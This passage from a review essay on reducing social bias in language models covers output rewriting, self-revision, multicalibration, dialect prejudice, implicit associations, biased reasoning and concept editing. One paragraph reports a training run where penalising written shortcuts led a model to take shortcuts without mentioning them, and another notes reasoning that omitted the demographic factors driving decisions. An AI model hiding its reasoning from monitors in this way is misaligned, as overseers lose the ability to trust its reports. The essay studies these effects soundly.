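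Ranjan and colleagues claim that errors like these occur but do not measure how often. A language model that rewrites whole sentences could also detect that a passage is about pregnancy and leave it unchanged.

Rewriting can also invent facts. In an example from Wan and Chang, a model-generated review described a professor called Emily as "incredibly approachable and always willing to help her students". In the rewritten version, she "consistently provides insightful feedback on assignments". This sounds more agentic, but the original didn't mention her feedback, and the rewrite drops the praise for being approachable. If a student had written the review, the edit would have attributed a claim to them that they never made.

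### A test on combined groups

Wan and Chang's test of this rewriting method is the most direct evidence on whether correction works for combined groups. To measure bias, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences in each text from the percentage of agentic ones, averaged the results for each group, and took the variance of these averages across groups. Zero variance means that all groups get equally agentic descriptions.

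On the full set of 5,400 prompts, this variance was larger for the eight combinations of race and gender than for either attribute alone. Most of the bias against combined groups looks like the sum of separate race and gender effects rather than an effect of the combination itself. If the two effects simply added up, the combined variance would be about 41 for ChatGPT, 54 for Mistral and 68 for Llama 3. The measured values were 44, 57 and 74.

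They then tested two corrections on biographies, professor reviews and reference letters, with 96 prompts for each. One added a fairness instruction to the original prompt, and the other had the model rewrite the sentences that the classifier labelled communal. The table gives the average variance across the nine combinations of three models and three text types.

| | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
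|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.8 | 35.9 | 70.4 |
| Fairness instruction | 40.1 | 36.3 | 66.9 |
| Selective rewriting | 15.5 | 24.7 | 63.4 |

Rewriting cut the average by about a third for gender and for race, but by only a tenth for combined groups. The variance for combined groups fell in six of the nine settings (for example, from 87 to 29 in ChatGPT's professor reviews) but rose in the other three (from 90 to 137 in Llama 3's).

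This result appears to fit what critics of output correction would predict, but chance may explain much of it. Dividing 96 prompts among eight groups leaves only about 12 texts per group, and chance differences between such small groups add to the variance. If each text were a nine-sentence review, and every sentence were equally likely to be agentic or communal, the expected variance between groups would be about 93 even if the model treated everyone the same. Real sentences aren't this random, but chance could clearly account for much of the 70.4 in the table, and no correction can remove that part. The full set of prompts has 75 to 300 texts per group, so chance affects it much less.

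Wan and Chang look more closely at Mistral's professor reviews, one of the settings where rewriting made things worse. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the communal sentences would have had to become agentic to produce the change.

| Professors | Agentic sentences before | Agentic sentences after | Communal sentences converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 47.9% | 64.7% | 32% |
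| White women | 44.4% | 61.1% | 30% |
| Black men | 42.0% | 68.7% | 46% |
| Black women | 38.0% | 51.3% | 22% |

Every group's reviews became more agentic, but the gap between white men and Black women grew from 9.9 points to 13.4. The interaction between race and gender went from −0.5 points to −13.7. Black men now had the most agentic reviews of these four groups, and Black women still had the least agentic.

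By the earlier formula, the gap would have shrunk if the rewriting had converted the same share of sentences for everyone. It didn't shrink, possibly because the rewriting model reads the professor's name, and often the professor's race, so its own bias can affect the edit.

These figures are also uncertain because the groups are small and the "before" column seems to come from a different set of prompts. The gender variance calculated from that column is about 33, while the paper gives 0.05 for the uncorrected reviews in the smaller sample. The table plausibly illustrates how rewriting could create an intersectional bias, but it doesn't establish that rewriting did.

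### When revision makes answers worse

A model that revises its own answer can fix errors and can also spoil answers that were right. If its accuracy is $A$, and it fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, then accuracy changes by

$$(1-A)\,f - A\,s$$

At 50% accuracy, revision helps whenever it fixes a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the correct ones. At 95% accuracy, the share it fixes has to be more than 19 times the share it spoils.

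Feng and colleagues found that revision often does more harm than good. In one experiment, they forced a stereotyped step into a model's reasoning and let the model finish. Then they applied one of three corrections:

- **Self-refinement** has the model criticise its answer and rewrite it.
- **BiasFilter**, as they describe it in an appendix, uses a classifier to detect biased text and then triggers a new answer or a refusal. (This differs from the ranking procedure that BiasFilter's developers published.)
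- **Denying** tells the model that its previous answer contains bias or errors, whether or not it does.

All three tended to make the answers less accurate. Feng and colleagues explain that the models often refused to answer or produced incoherent rewrites. Because the researchers had planted the bias themselves, the experiment tests recovery from a particular kind of failure, not ordinary use.

They also asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to revise their answers without planting anything. The models' average scores over eight tests, six of fairness and two of general reasoning, fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a test involving toxic comments dropped from 72.4% to 20.6%. There were exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-8B's score on one set of stereotype questions, which rose from 33.5% to 57.8%.

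The harm was smaller for a model that Feng and colleagues had trained to correct itself. Self-refinement lowered its scores by an average of 0.2 points, denying by 1.3 and BiasFilter by 3.1. About half of BiasFilter's loss came from one test of predicting people's incomes. The paper attributes the loss to filtering that removes valid context but doesn't test this explanation.

Training made a large difference. A model trained only to give unbiased answers lost 34.1 points when asked to revise them, while one also trained on examples of corrections gained 0.3. So training can make revision safe, but the developer is then changing the model as well as correcting its output.

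*Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) reports much better results. In this method, the model reasons step by step, and a critic then gives the answer one point each for being coherent, comprehensive and objective. If the total is below three, the model revises its answer, up to three times. The critic can be the same model in the same conversation or a separate one. The table shows accuracy on 2,118 questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark described earlier.

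| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, told to avoid bias | Own critic, told to avoid bias | Llama 3 as separate critic, told to avoid bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.7% | 65.3% | 62.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 84.2% | 89.4% | 92.1% | 94.8% |

The remaining errors also leaned less towards stereotypes. When GPT-4o-mini answered directly, it gave more stereotyped answers than counter-stereotyped ones, and the difference was 11.5% of all questions. With Llama 3 as a critic, the difference fell to 2.5%.

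A critic seems to work better when it is separate from the conversation. One question asks whether a Hindu or a Mormon visitor to a farm was looking for an animal to sacrifice, and gives no evidence either way. GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu and gave its own reasoning three points out of three, while a separate copy gave the same answer zero. The critic's quality also matters. When GPT-3.5 criticised GPT-4o-mini and neither the question nor the revision prompt warned against bias, accuracy was 80.6%, lower than for direct answers.

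Part of the improvement comes from simply instructing the model to avoid bias. This instruction helped GPT-3.5 more than self-criticism did, and it accounted for most of the gain in GPT-4o-mini when that model was its own critic.

The larger problem is that Anantaprayoon and colleagues used only BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the correct response is always "unknown". A critic that objected to every definite answer would do very well on these questions but would spoil correct answers to questions that have one. Feng and colleagues' tests include many questions with definite answers, where overcorrection lowers the score. This difference in questions could explain much of the disagreement. Two other likely reasons are that the 2025 method stops revising once an answer gets full marks, and that at least one of its models is much larger.

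Neither study reports results for combined groups. Together they suggest that a good separate critic can reduce reliance on stereotypes and that a vague request to revise is risky.

### What guarantees for decisions require

Decisions, unlike text, can be corrected with mathematical guarantees, even for many overlapping groups. The simplest method is to use separate thresholds, as in the earlier interview example. If an employer wants to interview 70% of the qualified applicants in every group, it can look up the scores of past qualified applicants and set each group's threshold so that 70% of them pass. This closes the true positive rate gap on those records, apart from ties. It will also nearly close the gap for new applicants if they resemble the old ones and each group in the records is large enough. With only 10 qualified Black women in the records, the actual pass rate for qualified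 Black women could easily be 15 points away from 70%.

Multicalibration corrects the scores themselves. Suppose a model estimates the probability $p(x)$ that an applicant $x$ is qualified, and let $y$ be 1 if the applicant really is qualified and 0 if not. The model is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ if, for every group $g$ on a chosen list and every score $v$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - p(x) \mid x \in g,\; p(x) = v\,]\,\big| \le \alpha$$

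In words, a score of 0.6 should mean about a 60% chance of being qualified for women, for Black applicants and for Black women alike. The basic algorithm is short:

1. Look for a group and a score where the average error exceeds $\alpha$. For example, 75% of the Black women with a score of 0.6 might turn out to be qualified.
2. Shift the scores of those people by the average error, here from 0.6 to 0.75.
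3. Repeat until no such case remains, ignoring any that make up less than a share $\gamma$ of all applicants.

Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, but the process can't go round in circles. Shifting a share $s$ of applicants by their average error $\delta$ lowers the model's mean squared error by $s\delta^2$, which is at least $\gamma\alpha^2$. The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there are at most $1/(\gamma\alpha^2)$ corrections. For $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 5,000. (Multicalibration makes scores equally reliable, but doesn't equalise the rates of favourable decisions.)

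Both methods need a numerical score, each person's attributes, a record of the correct outcome and enough cases to compare the groups. A word filter has only a text and a list of words. The correct outcome is the hardest of the missing inputs to supply, because an applicant can turn out to be qualified, but there is no single correct letter to write about her.

A developer could still multicalibrate the classifier inside a filter, since it produces scores and people have labelled its training texts. Its scores would then match the labels equally well for men and women in each dialect. But if the labellers were too quick to call Black men's tweets hateful, as Kim and colleagues suspect, the classifier would reproduce their error.

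## Evidence that bias lies in a model's representations and reasoning

Ranjan and colleagues also object that output correction leaves the causes of bias in place, because the bias arises in the model's representations and reasoning. Saying that a model is biased internally can mean at least three things:

- **A decodable attribute.** A classifier can predict a person's race or sex from the model's vectors.
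- **An encoded association.** The vectors tie a group to a stereotype, for example by placing "nurse" closer to words for women than to words for men.
- **A causal feature.** Something in the vectors contributes to a biased decision, so changing it and nothing else would change the decision.

Each of these can occur without the others. A translation model needs information about gender to choose between "he" and "she", but that information need not involve a stereotype. A model could link nursing with women but not use that link when it scores CVs. And a hiring model could mark down gaps in employment, which would hurt many mothers, through a feature that represents career breaks and has no special connection with sex.

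Decodability, association and causation need different tests. The leakage experiments described earlier show that attributes can often be decoded from a model's vectors. Distances between vectors can reveal associations. Showing that information in the vectors affects the model's behavior requires intervening on them, as in *Amnesic Probing*.

Several of the best-known studies rely on outputs alone, often because companies keep their models' vectors private. Any bias in the output trivially comes from inside the model, since the model computes its output from its vectors. The evidence is more informative when a model seems fair on direct tests but still shows bias on indirect ones.

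### Word vectors after debiasing

The classic evidence for encoded associations comes from older systems that give each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Researchers had defined a word's gender bias as how far its vector points towards "he" and away from "she":

$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{\text{he}} - \vec{\text{she}})$$

Two debiasing methods used this definition. One deletes the gender direction from the already trained vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". The other trains new vectors with most of the gender information in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

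In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether gender bias remained in word vectors after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, by the original measure, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using gender information. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict which gender a word had leaned towards before debiasing, and tested it on 4,000 others.

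| | Deleted direction, before | Deleted direction, after | Dropped coordinate, ordinary vectors | Dropped coordinate, debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster for their gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

A made-up example with two coordinates shows how words can stay grouped by gender stereotype after the gender direction is removed. The first coordinate is the gender direction, and the second measures how strongly a word relates to caring for people. "Nurse" is at (−0.6, 0.8), "caregiver" at (−0.7, 0.7) and "captain" at (0.6, −0.8). Deleting the first coordinate puts "nurse" at an equal distance from "he" and "she", but it is still close to "caregiver" and far from "captain".

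Some of that grouping is harmless, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a CV classifier could learn to mark down some words associated with women and then do the same to other such words. They didn't test such a classifier, so their results show that a word's gender association can be decoded from its representation and that words with similar associations group together, but not that this affects decisions.

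Zhang and colleagues also applied their adversarial method to word vectors, using the same definition of gender. Gonen and Goldberg expected it to fail in the same way but did not test it. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, tested it and got a better result. After adversarial training, the clusters matched gender for 66% of words, where 50% would mean complete mixing. The figure was 88.9% after deleting the gender direction and 99.4% without debiasing.

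This is weak evidence because Kenna used only one short book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, which yielded vectors for 1,312 words. The adversarial vectors also had twice as much training as the others. Kenna did not test whether they still captured what words mean, which matters because scrambled vectors would also score close to 50%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adversarial training shares every weakness of simple deletion.

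### Prejudice against a dialect

Modern chat models rarely say anything hostile when someone asks them about Black people. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for prejudice without mentioning race:

1. They collected tweets in African-American English and in Standard American English. Some were translations of each other, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am".
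2. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy".
3. They compared the probabilities for the two dialects. In the translated pairs the meaning is the same, so any difference must come from the dialect.

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated them with adjectives that were all positive, such as "brilliant". The adjectives the models most strongly associated with African American English were all negative.

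They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to find out what training on human feedback contributes, since only GPT-3.5 had that training. The table gives the average favourability of the top adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African-American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement on direct questions is large, but the change for dialect is small and could easily be chance. With only nine prompts per model, the experiment might have missed a modest real improvement in dialect. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

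The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African-American English and 62.1% if it was in Standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African-American English and 22.8% for Standard English. They also matched speakers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues concluded from further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't adequately explain the stereotypes.

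The design is strong evidence that dialect in the input can change a model's decision, although courts don't decide cases based on a tweet and the newest of the 12 models was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Something in the vectors must carry that influence, but the experiment doesn't locate it or establish whether it represents race, class, education or some mixture.

### Associations in models that pass direct tests

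Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a test that psychologists use on people. The model gets two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices. It has to write one of the names after each word. The bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{wedding words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}} + \frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}} - 1$$

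If Julia gets six wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets one wedding word and five office words, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or 0.58. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means a complete split along stereotyped lines.

Researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias on 19 of them. GPT-4 had seemed almost unbiased on existing benchmarks, correctly declining to choose on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. Yet in one response it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words on a list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

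In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. These decisions were also biased on 19 stereotypes, though less strongly. In GPT-4, a one-unit increase in the association score went with a 2.68-fold increase in the odds of a biased decision. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, with the word list first, so it may partly have been staying consistent with what it had just written.

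Both tests also make the model divide things between two people, which can turn a slight leaning into a complete split. GPT-4 was less biased when the question concerned only one person, such as whether Julia should lead the management workshop.

In a rare direct test of a text filter on this kind of bias, reported in the supplement to their paper, Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4's answers through a moderation tool. It flagged none of the decisions for 20 of the 21 stereotypes, and 3.1% for the other one. It did little better on the word lists, where it flagged nothing for 18 stereotypes and at most 16.7% for any of the rest. The tool is designed to detect hate, harassment, violence and similar content, so a filter built to detect stereotypes might do better, but a decision such as "Ben should lead the management workshop" contains very little for any filter to detect.

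### When a model does not represent race

In the largest run, GPT-4 scored 0.998 for linking "black" with unpleasant words, but about zero when typical African and European family names replaced "black" and "white". The model may have been treating the two words as colours.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated this with Llama 3, which is available in versions from before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and inoffensive. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for instance, "black" is related to "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model should score close to 0% on the explicit prompts and 50% on the implicit ones.

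| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5% when racially distinctive names replaced "black" and "white". It was 93.6% when the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" were colours, about the same as in the default version.

The team then looked inside the smaller 8-billion-parameter version:

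1. They ran the model on the word-pairing prompts and saved its vectors for "black" and "white".
2. They ran it on a second prompt, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour, and put the saved vectors in the place of the blank.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of each answer, and subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color".

A positive score means the vectors represent colour more than race. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly mentioned colours (0.189). With names it scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context was clear. Before alignment, the model scored −0.022, close to an even mixture of the two.

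Finally, Sun and colleagues took the vectors for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the word-pairing prompts. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The intervention worked best in early layers, especially layers 5 to 14 of 32, and had little or no effect after layer 18. Because the text of the prompt stayed the same, this is evidence that the model's internal representation of race causally affects its answers. A stronger representation of race made the answers less biased, which is the opposite of the effect that most debiasing methods rely on. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards against racism activate only when it represents race.

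Fine-tuning the model to read "black" and "white" as racial terms cut biased pairings even more, to about 42%. That result is harder to interpret because one example answer in the training data discusses unequal treatment of Black and white employees. The model may therefore have learned to avoid stereotypes directly.

The original pairings may not reflect racial bias. If a model treats "black" as a colour, it may link the word with "awful" because of what English speakers associate with darkness. The low score with names fits this explanation. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is sensible for text that people will read, but an association can meet it without showing that the model links Black people with weapons.

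The internal experiments may not explain the larger model's behaviour, which was surprising because that model showed little or no bias on explicit prompts. The aligned 8-billion-parameter version, by contrast, gave biased answers to 61.1% of them.

### Biased reasoning and biased answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A filter can scan this reasoning, unlike the model's internal vectors. The reasoning can also affect the answer, because the model processes it along with the question.

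*Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studied two small models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. In one BBQ question, a Muslim and a Mormon both run from a building shortly before a bomb explodes, and the model is asked who probably planted it. One of the models first wrote that it was hard to say. It then mentioned extremist groups, described Mormons as unlikely bombers and chose the Muslim.

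GPT-4o scored each reasoning step from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme bias). The analysis focused on questions about age, where the reasoning models did worst. Steps that led to right answers mostly scored 0, while scores for those that led to wrong answers shifted towards 2. But some right answers followed one or two biased steps, and in some cases the model mentioned a stereotype only to reject it.

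They then gave the reasoning to ordinary models, once in full and once without any step that scored above 0. The table covers questions that the reasoning model got wrong.

| Model given the reasoning | Its own earlier answers | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy without biased steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | 5.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Right | 16.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong | 2.3% | 12.3% |
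| Qwen 2.5 32B | Wrong | 1.7% | 54.3% |

These gains may overstate the effect of removing bias, because GPT-4o's instructions included the correct answer. It may have marked some steps as biased because they led to a wrong answer, so removing them would also have removed the wrong conclusion. The experiment didn't test the effect of removing steps at random. In the top two rows, the models had answered every question correctly on their own, so even the cleaned reasoning made them less accurate.

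It isn't clear whether reasoning makes models more biased overall. Wu and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two models were more accurate than the ordinary versions on BBQ's ambiguous questions (90% against 82% for Llama 8B, and 95% against 93% for Qwen 32B). *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares the same pairs of models on the same benchmark and reports the reverse (78.9% against 80.0% for Llama, and 91.7% against 98.7% for Qwen). Differences in the prompts may explain the conflicting results, since Wu and colleagues found that the models' answers depended heavily on wording.

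In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly biased reasoning correlates with biased answers in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to label the reasoning as biased or not. The correlation was positive in most categories but always below 0.6.

That correlation may understate the link. The study counted every wrong answer as biased, even one that went against the stereotype, and nobody checked Llama's labels against human judgement at scale. Errors in either measure tend to weaken a correlation. The same study found that inserting biased reasoning into the prompt made all five models' answers worse, while inserting unbiased reasoning generally improved them. The two studies are compatible, since biased reasoning can lead to biased answers and a model can also give a biased answer after reasoning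 that looks fair.

### Whether checking the reasoning would help

The size of the correlation limits what a check on the reasoning could achieve. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are biased and 200 follow biased reasoning. If the correlation is 0.5, 120 answers are in both groups. A perfect detector of biased reasoning would catch those 120 biased answers, miss the other 80, and wrongly flag 80 unbiased ones.

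Real detectors are imperfect. The best one that Rajwal and colleagues tried, a language model acting as a judge, had an average F1 score of 0.84 against Llama's labels. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) A system would also have to improve the answers in the cases it caught, and Feng and colleagues found that corrections after a biased step often left the answers less accurate.

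Another risk of training a model to avoid biased reasoning is that it might learn to leave the stereotype out of its written reasoning and still give the same answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a similar effect with shortcuts rather than stereotypes. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Checking the reasoning therefore seems more useful for choosing which answers to review than for training the model.

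### What this means for filters and adversaries

This evidence counts directly against text filters because the biased outputs in these experiments, such as "convicted" or a choice of workshop leader, look ordinary.

Adversarial debiasing already acts on representations, so pointing out that the bias is internal isn't a sufficient objection to it. A critic has to argue that the adversary acts on the wrong layer, attribute or feature.

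Engineers often attach the adversary to the encoder's final vector, but bias may be clearer in an earlier layer. In an aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Bai and colleagues measured how closely bias in the vectors tracked bias in the model's answers across the 21 stereotypes. The correlation was 0.73 at layer 13 but only 0.30 at layer 32, the last layer. With so few stereotypes, both figures are uncertain (the 95% intervals are roughly 0.44 to 0.88 and −0.15 to 0.65). The layer 13 figure is also likely to be an overestimate because it was the highest of 32 correlations. Sun and colleagues' early-layer results also suggest that bias may be clearer before the final layer.

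Gradient reversal sends the adversary's signal back through any earlier layers that aren't frozen, but it changes them only enough to fool an adversary at the end of the network. Yin and colleagues had some success attaching an adversary to every layer, so this problem has at least a partial remedy.

An adversary can be trained on the wrong attribute. Suppose a company trains one with race labels from its personnel records. Many Black applicants write in Standard English, so the adversary could do badly at predicting race while the vectors still reveal who writes in African-American English. The prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found would then survive. In the tweets Elazar and Goldberg studied, the race labels largely tracked dialect, so their adversary had roughly the right target, but it still left some of the information in the vectors.

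An adversary that predicts only how close a word is to "he" or "she" could miss stereotypes that link neutral words to each other, although Kenna's small experiment suggests that this is not inevitable. The results of Sun and colleagues raise a more serious concern. If a chat model's safeguards depend on representing race, an adversary that hides race could weaken them. This concern applies mainly to aligned models, since a plain CV classifier has no such safeguards. It is untested because none of these studies trained an adversary in a chat model.

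### How little of the evidence concerns combined attributes

Almost all of these findings concern one attribute at a time. The studies of word vectors tested gender, Hofmann and colleagues tested dialect, and Sun and colleagues tested race. Bai and colleagues covered 21 stereotypes but tested each separately.

The exceptions all come from BBQ's combined questions. Bai and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly declined to choose on at least 99.9% of the ambiguous ones. This does not rule out bias, because GPT-4 also did well on BBQ's single-attribute questions but showed bias on the indirect tests. The two reasoning models that Wu and colleagues studied were right on 94% to 99% of the ambiguous combined questions, compared with 69% and 77% for age, but the detailed analysis of reasoning steps covered only age. The correlations that Rajwal and colleagues measured also stayed below 0.6 for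 the combined categories.

Researchers could easily extend the indirect tests by running the word-association test once with names of Black and white men and once with names of Black and white women. If a model linked Black men with weapons at a score of 0.9 and Black women at 0.1, pooling the two would give a score of about 0.5 and hide the difference.

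## What happens when the representations themselves are edited

If biased decisions come from information in a model's vectors, then changing that information should change the decisions, even where instructions and filters have failed. Editing has worked well against racial bias and against sex bias in hiring decisions. That does not guarantee it will work for combinations of race and sex, which depends partly on the geometry of the vectors.

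### How concept editing works

Concept editing changes a model's internal vectors while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did it as follows:

1. They ran a model on short synthetic texts about people, such as applicants for jobs or credit. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for Black people, white people, women and men.
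2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each coordinate by its usual spread and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $u$ for race and another for gender.
3. They found the neutral value $b$, which lies halfway between the two groups' averages along $u$.
4. When the model read a real résumé, they shifted every vector at every layer to the neutral value along both directions.

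In symbols, a vector $v$ becomes

$$v' = v - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race},\, \text{gender}\}} (v \cdot u_d - b_d)\, u_d$$

Suppose that, for one attribute, the groups' average vectors are (4, 4) and (1, 0), and both coordinates have the same spread. The direction is (0.6, 0.8), the averages lie at 5.6 and 0.6 along it, and the neutral value is 3.1. A résumé with the vector (5, 2) lies at 4.6, so the edit subtracts 1.5 times the direction and leaves (4.1, 0.8). Nullspace projection deletes the direction altogether, so it would subtract 4.6 times the direction. This much larger change left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials.

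### What LEACE guarantees

An earlier method comes with a proof. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a person's group if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. This makes sense because a linear classifier's average score for a group is the same as its score for the group's average vector. Their method makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

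$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the group labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for an attribute with two values. In a test on 18 parts of speech, LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions, while nullspace projection removed 360 and still did not erase all the part-of-speech information.

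This guarantee doesn't hold for the edit that Karvonen and Marks published. Dividing by the spread generally turns the direction slightly away from the line between the two averages, so shifting along that direction doesn't make the averages equal.

LEACE guarantees only that an attribute is hidden overall, which, as with adversarial debiasing, doesn't ensure equal true positive rates. On biographies encoded by BERT, LEACE cut the root-mean-square true positive rate gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes hiding an attribute overall from hiding it within each category of the task.

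Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the attribute after the edit. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without doing damage, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested their edit on 111 real résumés of IT workers, varying the names and pronouns. With a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. The instruction became unreliable once the prompt included a description of a real company from its careers page or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

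Adding a description of Meta widened the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates from 2 points to 11 in Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. When gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The edit requires access to a model's vectors, so the researchers tried it on four models with public weights. It cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the only sign of race was a college affiliation, such as Howard University. The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and the interview rates are for the prompts with realistic context.

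| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Interview rate, before | Interview rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General ability fell only slightly except in Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rate also rose by 13.5 points. Correcting bias can't explain all of that rise, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Closing an 11-point racial gap by giving everyone the higher rate would add only 5.5 points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another 5.5. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general. The drop for Mistral may be partly due to the edit lowering the favoured groups' rate towards that of the others.

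This is good evidence that the race and gender directions help to cause the gaps, because the directions came from synthetic texts and still worked on real résumés. The experiment also counts against text filters. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's demographic details, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a filter would have had nothing to catch. (The edit's only direct competitor was prompting. The study didn't try an adversary or an output filter.)

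The researchers edited race and gender together but measured the racial and gender gaps separately, and they left intersectional bias to future work. A gap between Black and white candidates averages over Black women and Black men, whom GPT-3.5 treated quite differently in An and colleagues' study. The résumés used names such as Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, which signal both race and gender, so the existing results could probably be split into four groups.

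Other edits have had weaker results. Chand and colleagues found that correcting one bias often worsened others, but they edited at most the last five layers of each model. That may be too late, since Sun and colleagues' intervention on racial associations had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that shifting the vectors reduced one measure of preference for Standard American English by 7% to 21% across six models.

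### Removing a stereotype before the decision

Arzaghi and colleagues tested the diagnosis in another way. They weakened a gender stereotype first and then checked whether later decisions became fairer. Their method changes the model's weights, using questions like the earlier one about who has difficulty repaying loans. The training has four aims:

- to lower the probability of the stereotyped answer
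- to raise the probability of the opposite answer
- to shrink the squared difference between the two probabilities
- to keep the model close to its original behaviour on neutral questions

They then fine-tuned the models to make predictions from personal records. The table gives the gap between the two answers' probabilities, followed by the gap between men and women in how often the model predicted an income above $50,000.

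| Model | Stereotype gap, before | Without the third aim | With all four aims | Income gap, before (points) | Income gap, after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.390 | 0.059 | 30.8 | 30.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.614 | 1.000 (reversed) | 0.092 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.984 (reversed) | 0.029 | 34.2 | 33.1 |

Without the third aim, two of the models swung to the opposite stereotype. With it, the stereotype gap fell by 85% to 93%, but the income gap fell by at most about a point. As in the earlier census experiment, even a perfectly accurate model would show some income gap. The models' scores on equality of odds improved a little more, by 2 to 4 points.

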